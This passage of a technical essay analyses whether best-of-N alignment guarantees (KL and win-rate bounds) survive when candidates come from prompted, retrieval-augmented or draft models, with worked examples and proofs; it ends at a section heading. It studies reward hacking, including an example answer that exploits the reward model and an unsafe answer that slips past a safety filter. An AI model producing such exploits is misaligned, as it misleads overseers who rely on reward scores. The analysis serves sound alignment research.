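# Do steered proposal distributions break the guarantees of best-of-N alignment?

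## Best-of-N sampling and what steering changes

Best-of-N sampling is a way to get better answers from a language model without retraining it. The model writes N answers to a query, a second model scores them, and the user receives the answer with the highest score. The method is simple enough that researchers have proved limits on how far selection shifts the distribution of the model's outputs and on how often the selected answer beats one chosen without scoring. They have also measured when extra samples start to do harm.

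All of this work assumes that the N answers come from the model whose behaviour one wants to keep. In practice, people often steer the model first by adding a system prompt, pasting in retrieved documents, or letting a smaller, cheaper model write the answers. The answers then come from a different distribution, and whether a guarantee still holds depends on which guarantee it is and what one wanted it for.

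### The basic terms

For any query x, a language model assigns a probability to every possible response y. The *reference model* p is the unsteered model's distribution over responses. If the query is "What is the capital of France?", a competent reference model puts nearly all its probability on responses that contain "Paris".

*Best-of-N* draws N independent responses from p, scores each with a *reward model* and returns the highest scorer. The returned response follows a new distribution, the *selected distribution* p_N. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses a toy model with two responses, one good and one bad, each with probability one half. Best-of-2 returns the bad response only when both draws are bad, so the good response has probability three quarters under p_2.

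The reward model's score is the *proxy reward*. The *true reward* is the quality that the score stands in for, such as whether a proof is correct or advice is helpful. The two can diverge widely. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a production system in which a revised prompt raised an automated judge's pass rate for explanation quality from 23.1% to 80.0%. The revision had added vocabulary that the judge rewarded, but the system's precision at finding defects, its actual task, did not change.

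*KL divergence*, KL(P‖Q), compares two distributions by averaging log P(y)/Q(y) over responses y drawn from P. The order matters because the responses are drawn from the first distribution. The divergence is measured in nats. It is zero when the distributions are identical and infinite when P can produce a response that Q cannot. In the toy model, KL(p_2‖p) is ¾ log 1.5 + ¼ log 0.5, or about 0.13 nats.

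*Win rate* is the chance that a response from one distribution outscores a response from another, with ties counting half. In the toy model, a response from p_2 has a win rate of 62.5% against a fresh response from p.

The *steered proposal* q is the distribution that the N responses are sampled from after the model is steered, and q_N is the distribution of the response that best-of-N returns. If a system prompt tells the model to reply in French, q puts most of its probability on French sentences, even where p favors English.

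### Three results and their uses

The best-known result limits how far selection can move the output:

KL(p_N‖p) ≤ log N − (N−1)/N

Beirami and colleagues proved that the right-hand side is an upper bound on the divergence, though many earlier papers had treated it as the exact value. In the toy model with N = 2, the bound is 0.19 nats and the actual divergence is 0.13. The two are close when no response is likely to appear twice among the N draws, which is usually the case for long answers. The bound grows slowly with N, from 1.8 nats at N = 16 to 3.6 at N = 100 and 5.9 at N = 1,000.

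People use this bound as an assurance that the output has not drifted far. They also use it to compare alignment methods. Researchers often plot reward or win rate against KL, and they use the formula to place best-of-N on the KL axis instead of measuring its KL. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) still uses log N − (N−1)/N as the conventional measure of optimization pressure in experiments that run up to N = 8,192, where it comes to about 8 nats.

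The win-rate bound is simpler. Best-of-N beats a single response from p at most N/(N+1) of the time, because the single response is another draw from the same model and is as likely as any of the others to be the best of the N+1. The bound is 94% at N = 16 and 99% at N = 100. Nearly all of the possible improvement in win rate comes from the first few dozen samples, which helps in deciding how many to draw. However, the same reward model is used to select the best-of-N response and to compare it with the single response, so the win rate measures proxy reward.

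As N grows, true reward can rise and then fall while proxy reward keeps rising. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, named this pattern *overoptimization* and fitted curves to it for best-of-N and reinforcement learning. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, found it on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. As N increased, accuracy under best-of-N rose above the base model's and then fell, although the reward model kept scoring the selected answers higher. A larger pool is more likely to contain good answers, but it is also more likely to contain bad answers that the reward model overrates.

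The two bounds hold for every model and every reward, but this last result requires some conditions on the rewards. Under those conditions, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) proved in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that the true-reward curve for best-of-N has at most one turning point, so it can improve steadily, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or decline from the start. People worry about the rise followed by a fall, where the practical question is when to stop. Khalaf and colleagues call the best stopping point the *hacking threshold* and give an algorithm for finding it. A more common but cruder precaution is a fixed KL budget, a maximum distance from the reference model that no optimized policy may exceed, which Aouad and colleagues describe as the consensus recipe.

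### What people want from a small KL

KL is a statistical distance that people use as a proxy for the properties they care about. Beirami and colleagues give the usual interpretation, that a small KL is desirable because it implies that the selected model largely keeps the reference model's capabilities. They also suggest that the bound could help a risk-management team guarantee that the model it serves "does not drift too far from a safe reference policy".

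In plain best-of-N, a response can be returned only if it was among the N draws, so selection can multiply the probability of any kind of response by at most N. If one in a million responses from p insults the user, at most one in ten thousand from best-of-100 will. An upper limit from testing on how often p gives some kind of response therefore also applies to best-of-N, once multiplied by N. Both this bound and the KL bound hold for each query separately.

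The case for reading KL as a measure of kept capabilities comes mostly from training, and it applies less well to other settings than people tend to assume. An appendix to *InfAlign* (2024) gives a theoretical argument that, for a simplified class of models, training on reward with a KL penalty gives exactly the same solution as training on the reward and the original fine-tuning task together. The penalty therefore stands in for what the model learned before. *InfAlign* applies the penalty to the raw model, not to the output of best-of-N, so that the model stays suitable for other tasks and other ways of using it.

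Experiments also support this. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) fine-tuned models on new tasks by several methods and measured how much of their earlier ability the models lost. The KL from the base model, measured on the new task, predicted this forgetting regardless of the training method. A quadratic curve in KL explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-classification experiment and 71% in language models.

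This evidence applies to best-of-N only in part, for two reasons. Selection does not change the model's weights, so the model forgets nothing, and switching selection off restores the old behavior. The forgetting law of Shenfeld and colleagues also uses a different direction of the divergence, averaging over responses from the *base* model, which is KL(p‖p_N) here. When repeated draws and ties are rare, this is roughly N − 1 − log N, or 94 nats at N = 100, compared with 3.6 nats for KL(p_N‖p). Best-of-N rarely returns responses that would be unusual for p, but it stops returning most of the responses p ordinarily produces.

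Even for trained models, closeness on one task is weak evidence about another. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that keeping a model close on its current task prevents forgetting only when the new data resemble the old. A small KL(p_N‖p) therefore supports the safety reading better than the capability reading, though the safety reading still depends on having reason to trust p.

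### How steering enters

Developers most often steer a model with text, by putting a system prompt or a few worked examples before the user's query. The same network then computes probabilities given that extra text, so the reference model p(y|x) becomes the steered proposal q(y|x) = p(y|c, x), where c is the added text. Mahmud, Nakamura and colleagues (2026) study this arrangement in *Inference-Aware Prompt Optimization for Aligning Black-Box Large Language Models*. A frozen model, accessible only through its interface, receives a query and a prompt from a fixed list and writes N independent completions, and best-of-N picks one. The researchers search over the prompt and N together because the best prompt for a single sample may not be the best for many.

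For these purposes, one network with two different prompts counts as two models. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (Oyama, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) places hundreds of language models on a map in which squared distance approximates KL divergence. A model with and without an added phrase such as "Let's think step by step" occupies two different points on the map. Adding the phrase moves different models in a similar direction, and the effects of two changes to a prompt roughly add up.

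Best-of-N sampling has a KL ceiling of log N − (N−1)/N, but prompting has no comparable limit. Wahi points out that limiting a prompt's length does not usefully limit the KL it causes. A one-line prompt can change a model's behaviour far more than a page of instructions.

Some people steer because they want a large change. In *PosteriorBench*, Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) look for ways to make a small model produce rare behaviours more often, so that researchers can study them. The model ordinarily shows these behaviours in between one in ten and one in a hundred thousand responses. Prompts are an easy way to raise the rate, but the responses they elicit stay far, in KL, from the ones the unprompted model gives when it does show the behaviour. A steered model can thus show the same behaviour as the reference model in quite different words.

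Retrieval also works through the context, but a search system chooses the added text for each query, so the distance between q and p varies by query. A document that repeats what the model learned in training barely changes the distribution, while one with an unfamiliar fact or hidden hostile instructions can change it a lot. If all N candidates share one set of documents, they are independent draws once those documents are fixed. If the search is random and each candidate gets its own documents, the candidates are independent draws from a mixture over possible searches. The theorems apply in both cases, but to different distributions q.

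Using a draft model is the most drastic substitution. A smaller model generates the candidates because this takes less compute, so q and p come from different networks. The small model may almost never produce the answers that the large one is good at, and it may make mistakes that the large one would almost never make.

### Is the theorem true, and is it about the right model?

Steering raises two questions that are easy to confuse, namely whether a theorem about best-of-N is still true and whether it still describes the model we care about.

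The KL and win-rate bounds still hold under steering because they require only N independent draws from some distribution, regardless of where that distribution came from. If the steered distribution q replaces the original distribution p throughout, KL(q_N‖q) is still at most log N − (N−1)/N. But if the system prompt tells the model to be as rude as possible, this only guarantees that best-of-4 stays within 0.64 nats of a very rude model. The assurance people wanted concerned KL(q_N‖p), the distance from the model they had tested.

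The same ambiguity affects the other two results. A win rate of N/(N+1) over q could reflect better or worse answers than the same win rate over p. A stopping point found by sampling from p may not suit q, because steering changes how often the samples include answers that the reward model scores wrongly.

The same problem came up earlier in the theory of AI agents, in discussion of *quantilization*, a proposal for cautious optimization in which an agent picks at random among the better actions of a trusted distribution instead of taking the single best action. *Embedded Agency* (2019) presents the idea as appealing but raises the question, "Where do 'trusted' distributions come from?" For language models, they usually come from testing. If a company ran all its safety tests with its own system prompt in place, the prompted model is the one it has grounds to trust, and q is the right baseline.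 If the tests covered the bare model and a customer added the prompt afterwards, the right baseline is p. Retrieval is harder to settle, because nobody can test in advance with documents that the search system has yet to find.

### An example with three answers

Suppose a query has three possible answers. A is ordinary and passable, G is good, and H exploits a weakness in the reward model. For example, H might be a confidently worded, well-formatted proof that is wrong.

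| Answer | Proxy reward | True reward | Probability under p | Probability under q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (ordinary) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9899 | 0.69 |
| G (good) | 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| H (exploits the reward model) | just over 1 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |

The reward model scores A and G correctly and goes wrong only on H, which the reference model produces once in ten thousand answers. An evaluator who checked a thousand answers from p would most likely never see the mistake.

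The steering also looks reasonable. q could be the result of a system prompt that asks for complete and rigorous answers. The prompt makes G thirty times as likely and raises the average true reward of a single draw from 0.505 to 0.645. But it also makes H a hundred times as likely, so the number of good answers per exploit falls from a hundred under p to thirty under q.

Selection follows a simple rule in this example. Since H has the highest score, best-of-N returns it whenever it appears among the draws even once. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) builds a proof on a similar case, with a rare unsafe answer that slips past a learned safety filter and outscores the safe one. Best-of-N returns G when at least one G and no H turns up, and it returns A only when every draw is A. If a and h are the probabilities of A and H under whichever model supplies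 the draws, the three outcomes have these probabilities:

- A: a^N
- G: (1 − h)^N − a^N
- H: 1 − (1 − h)^N

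## What the proofs say when the steered model is the baseline

The three probabilities at the end of the example follow from one general rule. Best-of-N returns a response that scores no higher than y exactly when all N draws score no higher than y. Let F(y) be the probability that a single draw from q scores at most as high as y, and F⁻(y) the probability that it scores strictly lower. If no two responses have the same score, then

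q_N(y) = F(y)^N − F⁻(y)^N

Beirami and colleagues derived this rule for an unsteered model. The derivation requires only that the N draws be independent and come from one distribution, so it also applies to q. For answer G in the example, F is 0.99 and F⁻ is 0.69, so best-of-16 from q returns G with probability 0.99^16 − 0.69^16, or about 85%. It returns H 15% of the time and A 0.3%.

### Why the two bounds hold

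Suppose the responses are laid end to end along a line from 0 to 1, from the lowest score to the highest, and each takes up a length equal to its probability under q. In the example, A covers 0 to 0.69, G covers 0.69 to 0.99, and H covers 0.99 to 1. The response that covers a random point on the line is a sample from q, and the response that covers the rightmost of N random points is a sample from q_N.

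All N points fall to the left of a position v with probability v^N, so the rightmost point has density N v^(N−1). A single random point has density 1 everywhere. The KL divergence between the two is

∫₀¹ N v^(N−1) log(N v^(N−1)) dv = log N − (N−1)/N

where the last term arises because log v averages −1/N under the rightmost point's density.

This is the divergence between two random points, and we want the divergence between two random responses. Mapping points to responses discards information, since every point on G's stretch becomes the same response G. Discarding information can never increase a KL divergence (the data processing inequality), so KL(q_N‖q) is at most log N − (N−1)/N.

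The win-rate bound comes from the same picture. The single response that best-of-N competes against is one extra random point, and the best of the N points beats it N/(N+1) of the time. Sometimes both points land on the same response, which counts as a tie and scores half for each side. If the points themselves were compared, the best of the N would be ahead in more than half of those cases, because it tends to lie toward the right of any stretch it lands on. Ties can therefore only lower the win rate, so N/(N+1) is an upper bound.

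The win-rate bound for q requires that the comparison response also comes from q. Comparing with another distribution requires a further assumption. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) assumes a limit on the ratio of that distribution's probabilities to those of the model being sampled.

In the three-answer example at N = 16, KL(q_16‖q) is 1.27 nats, below its bound of 1.84, and the win rate against a fresh response from q is 0.862, below its bound of 0.941.

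### How the formula came to be read as an equality

The formula is exact when the distribution has no point masses, meaning that no single outcome has a positive probability. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*, a 2022 post on the mathematics of best-of-N, gave it as "the exact answer" under this condition. Early users treated language models as if they met the condition, but they don't, because any response a language model can write has some positive probability.

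Papers kept stating the KL formula as an equality because it is often nearly exact. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) states both the formula and the N/(N+1) win rate as equalities for continuous rewards. The paper acknowledges in a footnote that the true KL is smaller for discrete text, but argues that the difference hardly matters because individual responses are so improbable. More recent theory tends to use the formula as a bound, as *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) does in one step of a proof.

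Whether the difference matters depends on how often the model gives the same response twice. Let s be the chance that two independent draws from q are the same response, which is the sum of q(y)² over all responses. Beirami and colleagues proved that the true KL falls short of the formula by at most 2N(N−1)s, and that the true win rate falls short of N/(N+1) by at most (N−1)s/2. At N = 16 these bounds are 480s and 7.5s. If two draws match one time in a million, the KL formula is off by less than 0.0005 nats, which is negligible. In the three-answer example s is 0.57, and the bounds are too large to show that the formulas are close to the true values.

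The formula badly overestimates the KL when the top-scoring response is likely under q and N is large. If that response has probability ε, best-of-N can at most return it every time, so KL(q_N‖q) never exceeds log(1/ε), while the formula keeps growing with N. In the model with two equally likely responses, the true KL never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, but the formula gives 5.9 at N = 1,000. The OpenAI post estimated that best-of-N would need about 60,000 samples to reach 10 nats. If the top-scoring response has a probability above about 1 in 22,000, best-of-N can't reach 10 nats with any number of samples.

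The KL can also rise in steps. Beirami and colleagues built a case with five responses, in which the highest scorer has probability one in ten thousand and the other four are equally likely. The KL levels off early, as best-of-N settles on the second-best response, and climbs again only when N is large enough for the best one to appear among the samples. A flat KL curve therefore does not mean that selection has finished changing the output. At N = 1,000 the true KL is about 1.8 nats, less than a third of what the formula gives. The example was made to show the effect, but a reward-model exploit also looks like a rare response that outscores everything else.

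### What steering does to the gap

Steering often concentrates the model's output, which makes the formula looser. The best measurements are in *LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025), which estimates a model's *branching factor*. This is roughly the number of plausible next tokens (words or pieces of words) at each step, and formally the exponential of the entropy per token. In Llama models, alignment tuning, which trains a model to follow instructions and human preferences, divided the branching factor by two to five overall. At the start of a response, the reduction could be tenfold, from 12 to 1.2.

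Unlike a prompt, tuning changes the model's weights. But when Yang and colleagues gave untuned models a short opening in the style of a tuned one, such as "Sure", the branching factor fell quickly. They conclude that the narrow paths were already present in the untuned model and that the opening words lead into them.

The consequences for the KL formula depend mostly on response length. With a branching factor of 12 at every token, a model would have about 62 billion effective responses of ten tokens. With a branching factor of 1.2, it would have about six, and two draws would be identical at least 16% of the time. At 1.2 over a hundred tokens, it would have about 80 million. So a steering prompt can turn the formula from a good approximation into a poor one for short factual answers, but the formula usually remains close for long answers. An average over queries can still hide those where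 a single answer dominates.

Beirami and colleagues saw this on a real model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters. For the question "What is the capital of France?", the formula was already loose at around 20 samples. They chose the four test prompts by hand. In the main test, the reward was the model's own log-probability, so the best answer was always the most likely one. They found similar results with a reward for brevity, so the effect does not depend on using log-probability as the reward.

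Steering can also spread out the output distribution. Yang and colleagues raised the branching factor in the middle of a response by inserting unexpected context, and retrieved text may sometimes do the same. Steering also has this effect in the three-answer example. The unsteered model p gives answer A 99% of the time, and KL(p_16‖p) is only 0.27 nats, 1.56 below the formula. Under the steered model q, the shortfall is 0.57 nats. Almost all of it comes from answer G, which has a 30% probability under q and is usually the answer best-of-16 returns.

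This doesn't weaken the bound as a guarantee. If a developer needs the output to stay within 2 nats of q, best-of-16 satisfies that whether the formula is tight or loose. But the formula can mislead researchers who use it to place best-of-N on a chart. At N = 16 they would put both the steered and unsteered models 1.84 nats from their respective baselines, although in the example selection moved the steered model over four times as far as the unsteered one.

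### Estimating the KL instead

A better figure is available at little cost. Beirami and colleagues propose an estimator that needs only N and the probability ε of the response that best-of-N returned, under the model that generated it:

(1−ε)^N [log N + (N−1) log(1−ε) − (N−1)/N] + (1 − (1−ε)^N) log[(1 − (1−ε)^N)/ε]

The new formula treats the returned response as if it were the best one possible, covering the right-hand end of the line, and treats everything to its left as continuous. The result always lies between zero and the value of the old formula. It agrees with the old formula when ε is tiny, and approaches log(1/ε) when N is large enough that the returned response was almost sure to appear.

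With a steered model, ε must be the response's probability under q, which the steered model already computes as it generates the response. In the example at N = 16, the estimator gives 1.18 nats when best-of-N returns G and 1.83 when it returns H. Its average over the responses best-of-16 returns is 1.28, close to the true value of 1.27.

The estimate is slightly too high here, which is the safe direction. Beirami and colleagues conjecture that its average is never below the true KL, and this held in tens of thousands of randomly generated numerical tests. A related version of the estimate does have a proof, but it requires the probability of the best possible response, which one sampling run may never reveal. In the example, that version gives 1.83, hardly better than the formula. The estimator's weakness is its variance. If the returned response is sometimes common and sometimes rare, a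 single run can be far from the true value, so a usable figure requires averaging several runs.

### Is best-of-N a good use of KL?

Gui and colleagues derived the distribution with the highest win rate against the reference model for a given KL from it. For continuous rewards, this distribution multiplies the reference probabilities by an exponential function of each response's rank. Best-of-N multiplies them by a power of the rank instead and achieves nearly the same win rate. At the KL of best-of-2, the highest possible win rate is 67.6%, and best-of-2 reaches 66.7%. At N = 16, the two win rates differ by about one part in ten thousand.

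This result also holds for q. Once a developer has chosen a prompt, hardly any other method of selection or retraining can beat the prompted model more often than best-of-N does without moving further from that model, provided the same reward model judges the outputs. The theorem has no bearing on whether the prompt itself was worth its distance from the unsteered model.

### Other distances

KL is fairly insensitive to large probability ratios because it takes the logarithm of each ratio before averaging. *Chi-squared divergence* averages the squared difference between the ratio and one, under the baseline, so a few responses that have become much more likely can dominate it. *Rényi divergences* range from KL, at order 1, to the logarithm of the largest ratio, at infinite order.

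*Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) extends the KL bound to all of these divergences. The proof uses the data processing argument above, with exponential random variables in place of points on a line. Because the data processing inequality holds for a class of divergences, a single integral gives a bound for each one. The table shows some of these bounds with q as the baseline, next to the true values in the three-answer example.

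| Distance | Bound for best-of-N | Bound at N = 16 | True value in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL(q_N‖q) | log N − (N−1)/N | 1.84 | 1.27 |
| KL(q‖q_N) | N − 1 − log N | 12.23 | 3.50 |
| Chi-squared | (N−1)²/(2N−1) | 7.26 | 3.61 |
| Rényi, order 2 | log(N²/(2N−1)) | 2.11 | 1.53 |
| Total variation | N^(−1/(N−1)) − N^(−N/(N−1)) | 0.78 | 0.69 |

Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event. At N = 16 it is already 0.78, so the probability of some type of response may differ between best-of-16 and the steered model by as much as 78 percentage points. A KL divergence of 1.84 nats is therefore not a small change. The chi-squared bound grows roughly as N/2, while the KL bound grows only as log N, so increasing N affects a method that depends on squared probability ratios much sooner than one would expect from the KL bound.

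Mroueh also relaxed the proof's conditions. As *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) points out, the original proof assumes that there are finitely many responses and that no two share a score. Real reward models give ties, especially graders that only mark answers right or wrong. The relaxed version needs only that, once we know the score of the returned response, nothing else about how best-of-N picked it matters. Breaking ties at random satisfies this condition.

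KL also limits how much the proxy reward can improve. Mroueh shows that if the scores of responses from q have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the average score rises by at most σ√(2·KL). In the example we can take σ = 0.25, because all the scores lie within about half a point of each other. The KL formula then gives a maximum gain of 0.48, and the actual gain from best-of-16 is 0.34. Because σ describes the steered model's scores, selection can raise the average only slightly if the prompt makes all the responses score about the same.

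The same limit is severe for long outputs. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) finds that when a sequence's reward is the sum of the rewards of its m symbols, improving the average reward per symbol by a fixed amount takes a number of samples exponential in m. Long sequences all have nearly the same average reward, so the best of a few is barely better than the rest.

### Other ways of selecting

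Soft best-of-N picks randomly among the N draws, favoring higher scores, instead of always returning the top scorer. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* gives a KL bound for this method that holds at every level of randomness. The bound is looser than the usual formula when the top scorer is always returned, but exact when the choice ignores scores, because the output is then a draw from the baseline.

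Other systems select more often. They draw N continuations of a few dozen tokens, keep the best one and continue from there. Beirami and colleagues proved that the KL is at most the usual formula multiplied by the expected number of blocks. With N = 4 and four blocks, the bound is about 2.5 nats instead of 0.64. With a steered model, the bound requires all N continuations of a block to come from the same prompt and the same text so far, but that text can differ between runs.

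One can also keep sampling until a response reaches a threshold score. The KL from the baseline is then exactly log(1/w) and the win rate is 1 − w/2, where w is the chance that one draw reaches the threshold. Steering changes both by changing w. With a threshold of 1 in the example, w is 0.31 under the steered model q, which gives a KL of 1.17 nats and a win rate of 84.5% against q. Under the unsteered model p, w is 0.0101, which gives 4.6 nats and a win rate of 99.5% against p. Beirami and colleagues found a way to estimate this KL without access to any probabilities, so a developer who can only reach the model through its interface can use it. If sampling stops at draw M, the estimate is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(M−1), which is correct on average.

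### When the draws come from different prompts

So far all N draws have come from one fixed q. In practice, the distribution can change between draws, because developers may vary the prompt and search systems may return different documents. The two bounds behave differently in each of three common arrangements. In all three, the baseline is the *mixture* m, the distribution of a single response generated with a randomly chosen prompt or set of documents.

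When each sample uses a fresh random prompt, the responses are independent draws from m, as they are with a separate random search for each candidate. This is ordinary best-of-N from m, so both bounds hold.

Suppose the search system returns a random document set d, and all N draws use it. The draws are no longer independent, since a poor set of documents can make all of them worse. But given d, this is ordinary best-of-N from q_d, so its KL divergence from q_d is at most log N − (N−1)/N. KL divergence is jointly convex, so averaging both the best-of-N distribution and q_d over d gives a divergence no larger than the average of the separate ones. The same bound therefore holds against m, the average of q_d over d.

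For the win rate, let F_d(t) be the chance that a single response written with documents d scores at most t. The best of N scores at most t with probability F_d(t)^N. Raising to the Nth power is a convex function, so by Jensen's inequality

average of F_d(t)^N ≥ (average of F_d(t))^N

The right-hand side is the same probability for ordinary best-of-N from the mixture. With shared documents, the score is therefore at least as likely to fall below any given threshold, and the win rate against m cannot exceed N/(N+1).

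**A different fixed prompt for each sample.** Suppose a developer writes N prompts and draws one response with each. The draws are independent but come from different distributions, so both bounds can fail. Take N = 2 and suppose that any response to the second prompt outscores any response to the first. Best-of-2 then always returns the second prompt's response. The mixture m gives that response half the probability that the second prompt gives it, so the KL from m is log 2, or 0.693, against a bound of 0.193. A comparison response drawn from m comes from the first prompt half the time and always loses. Otherwise it comes from the second prompt and loses half the time, so the win rate of best-of-2 is 0.75, against a bound of 0.667.

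The table compares the three arrangements for these two prompts. It uses "documents" in place of "prompts" where the draws share them, and it assumes that no response repeats.

| Arrangement, N = 2 | KL from the mixture | Win rate against the mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh random prompt for each sample | 0.193 | 0.667 |
| One random document set for both samples | 0.193 | 0.583 |
| One sample from each prompt | 0.693 | 0.750 |
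| Usual bound | 0.193 | 0.667 |

The higher win rate is no accident of the example. With fixed prompts, the best of N scores at most t with probability F₁(t) × F₂(t) × … × F_N(t). The inequality of arithmetic and geometric means gives

F₁(t) × … × F_N(t) ≤ [(F₁(t) + … + F_N(t))/N]^N

and the right-hand side is again the probability for ordinary best-of-N from the mixture. Using each prompt once makes a low score at most as likely at every threshold, so the win rate against the mixture is always at least as high as with randomly picked prompts. The reason is that random picking can leave out the best prompt, while using each one once cannot. How much developers gain from varied prompts in practice is a matter for experiment.

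The KL bound rises by less than one nat over the usual formula. Best-of-N can return y only if at least one draw was y, and the chance of that is at most the sum of the N prompts' probabilities for y, which is N times m(y). Selection therefore multiplies the mixture's probability of any response by at most N, so the KL from m is at most log N. At N = 16, the ceiling rises from 1.84 to 2.77 nats. The win-rate ceiling becomes 1 − 1/(2N), which at N = 16 is 96.9% instead of 94.1%, because selection can at most put all its probability on the top 1/N of the mixture.

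Intermediate designs fall in between. For example, with four prompts and four samples from each, if one prompt's samples always beat the others', the KL from the mixture is about 2.02 nats and the win rate is 95%.

The log N ceiling also holds when the draws are not independent, because the chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their chances. If a developer shows the model its earlier attempts and asks for a better one, each draw depends on those before it, and neither of the original proofs applies. Selection still moves the output at most log N from the average distribution of the N attempts. But that average now depends on the whole procedure, including what the earlier attempts contain, so testing the prompts one at a time does not test it.

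## What the proofs say when the unsteered model is the baseline

A company that ran its safety tests on the unsteered model needs to know KL(q_N‖p), the distance between the responses it tested and the ones its users receive. The usual bound covers KL(q_N‖q) instead. The two are easy to connect. For any response y,

log [q_N(y)/p(y)] = log [q_N(y)/q(y)] + log [q(y)/p(y)]

and averaging both sides over the responses that best-of-N returns gives

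KL(q_N‖p) = KL(q_N‖q) + average of log(q/p) under q_N

The first term on the right is the effect of selection, which is at most log N − (N−1)/N. The second term measures how much more likely steering made the returned responses.

### Why the two distances don't add

That last term is the average of log(q/p) over the answers the reward model picks. KL(q‖p), the distance that steering moved the model, can't replace it because it averages log(q/p) over everything the steered model writes. In the three-answer example at N = 16, the two averages are very different.

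| Answer | log(q/p) | Probability under q | Probability under q_16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (ordinary) | −0.36 | 0.69 | 0.003 |
| G (good) | 3.40 | 0.30 | 0.849 |
| H (exploits the reward model) | 4.61 | 0.01 | 0.149 |
| Average of log(q/p) | | 0.82 | 3.57 |

The usual formula gives 1.84 nats, and adding KL(q‖p) = 0.82 gives 2.65, but the true distance from p is 1.27 + 3.57 = 4.84 nats. KL(q‖p) is small because the steered model still writes A most of the time, but best-of-16 discards nearly all of those answers and selects other answers that steering had made 30 or 100 times as likely.

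The exact correction is the covariance under q between q_N/q (how strongly selection favours a response) and log(q/p) (how strongly steering favoured it). Here it is 2.75 nats. It is positive whenever the prompt and the reward model favour the same responses, which we should expect because developers usually choose prompts that raise the reward.

The gap can be much larger than in the example. Suppose p produced H once in a trillion answers instead of once in ten thousand. KL(q‖p) would rise only from 0.82 to 1.00, because H makes up just 1% of q's answers, but KL(q_16‖p) would rise from 4.84 to 7.58. When steering makes one rare, top-scoring answer vastly more likely and leaves everything else alone, the average under q_N comes close to N times KL(q‖p).

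The covariance can also be negative. Suppose a large model p solves a hard problem 90% of the time, a small draft model q solves it 1% of the time, and a reliable checker scores the answers. If "right" and "wrong" are the only two responses, KL(q‖p) is 2.22 nats. Best-of-16 from the draft model returns a right answer 15% of the time, which lowers the distance from the large model to KL(q_16‖p) = 1.56 nats. Adding KL(q_16‖q) to KL(q‖p) would therefore overstate that distance.

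### Two bounds that do hold

The simplest repair uses the fact that an average can't exceed a maximum:

KL(q_N‖p) ≤ log N − (N−1)/N + largest value of log(q/p)

In the example this is 1.84 + 4.61 = 6.44 nats.

The same quantity also limits the probability of each kind of response. Steering multiplies the probability of any event by at most R, the largest value of q/p, and selecting the best of N samples multiplies it by at most N, so q_N(E) ≤ N·R·p(E). With R = 100 and N = 16, best-of-16 can return H at most 1,600 times as often as the unsteered model produces it, and the actual figure is 1,485.

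But R is usually enormous for long text, because the ratios multiply across tokens. If a prompt doubles the probability of every token in a particular 100-token response, the log-ratio for that response is 69 nats. We also can't measure R by sampling, because the largest ratio in a sample is only a lower bound on the true maximum.

A second bound replaces the maximum with a Rényi divergence of finite order. It rests on the Donsker–Varadhan inequality, which *Sibson α-Mutual Information and Its Variational Representations* (2024) states in the form needed here. For any two distributions P and Q and any bounded function f,

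average of f under P ≤ KL(P‖Q) + log(average of e^f under Q)

Take P = q_N, Q = q and f = (α−1) log(q/p) for some α above 1. The average of e^f under q is then the average of (q/p)^(α−1), and its logarithm is (α−1) D_α(q‖p) by the definition of the Rényi divergence. Dividing by α−1 gives

average of log(q/p) under q_N ≤ KL(q_N‖q)/(α−1) + D_α(q‖p)

and adding KL(q_N‖q) to both sides gives

KL(q_N‖p) ≤ α/(α−1) · KL(q_N‖q) + D_α(q‖p)

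At α = 2, the divergence is log(0.69²/0.9899 + 0.30²/0.01 + 0.01²/0.0001), or 2.35 nats. The bound is 6.02 nats with the formula for KL(q_N‖q) and 4.89 nats with its exact value. Other values of α trade off the bound's two terms differently.

| Order α | Bound using the formula (1.84) | Bound using the exact KL (1.27) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.02 | 4.89 |
| 2.5 | 5.78 | 4.84 |
| 3.5 | 5.70 | 4.90 |
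| Infinite | 6.44 | 5.87 |

The multiplier on the selection term grows without bound as α approaches 1. As α increases, the divergence approaches the largest log-ratio, so the simpler bound is the limiting case of this one.

The inequality also follows from an identity that Mroueh uses to study how reward improvement depends on the tails of the reward. *A Variational Characterization of Rényi Divergences* (2017) proves the version for orders above 1. Up to a scaling convention, D_α(q‖p) is the largest value of KL(r‖p) − α/(α−1) · KL(r‖q) over all distributions r. So for a given α, no smaller constant would work for every possible selection rule. The worst case is the distribution proportional to q^α p^(1−α). At α = 2.5, that is about 1% A, 83% G and 17% H. Best-of-16 happens to return nearly the same distribution, so the bound matches the true 4.84 to two decimals. If the reward model's highest-scoring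 responses were unrelated to the prompt, the gap between the bound and the true value would be much wider.

For real models, D_α has a milder form of the problem with R. One can at least try to estimate D_α because it is an average, but a few responses with huge ratios can dominate the average.

### Measuring the distance directly

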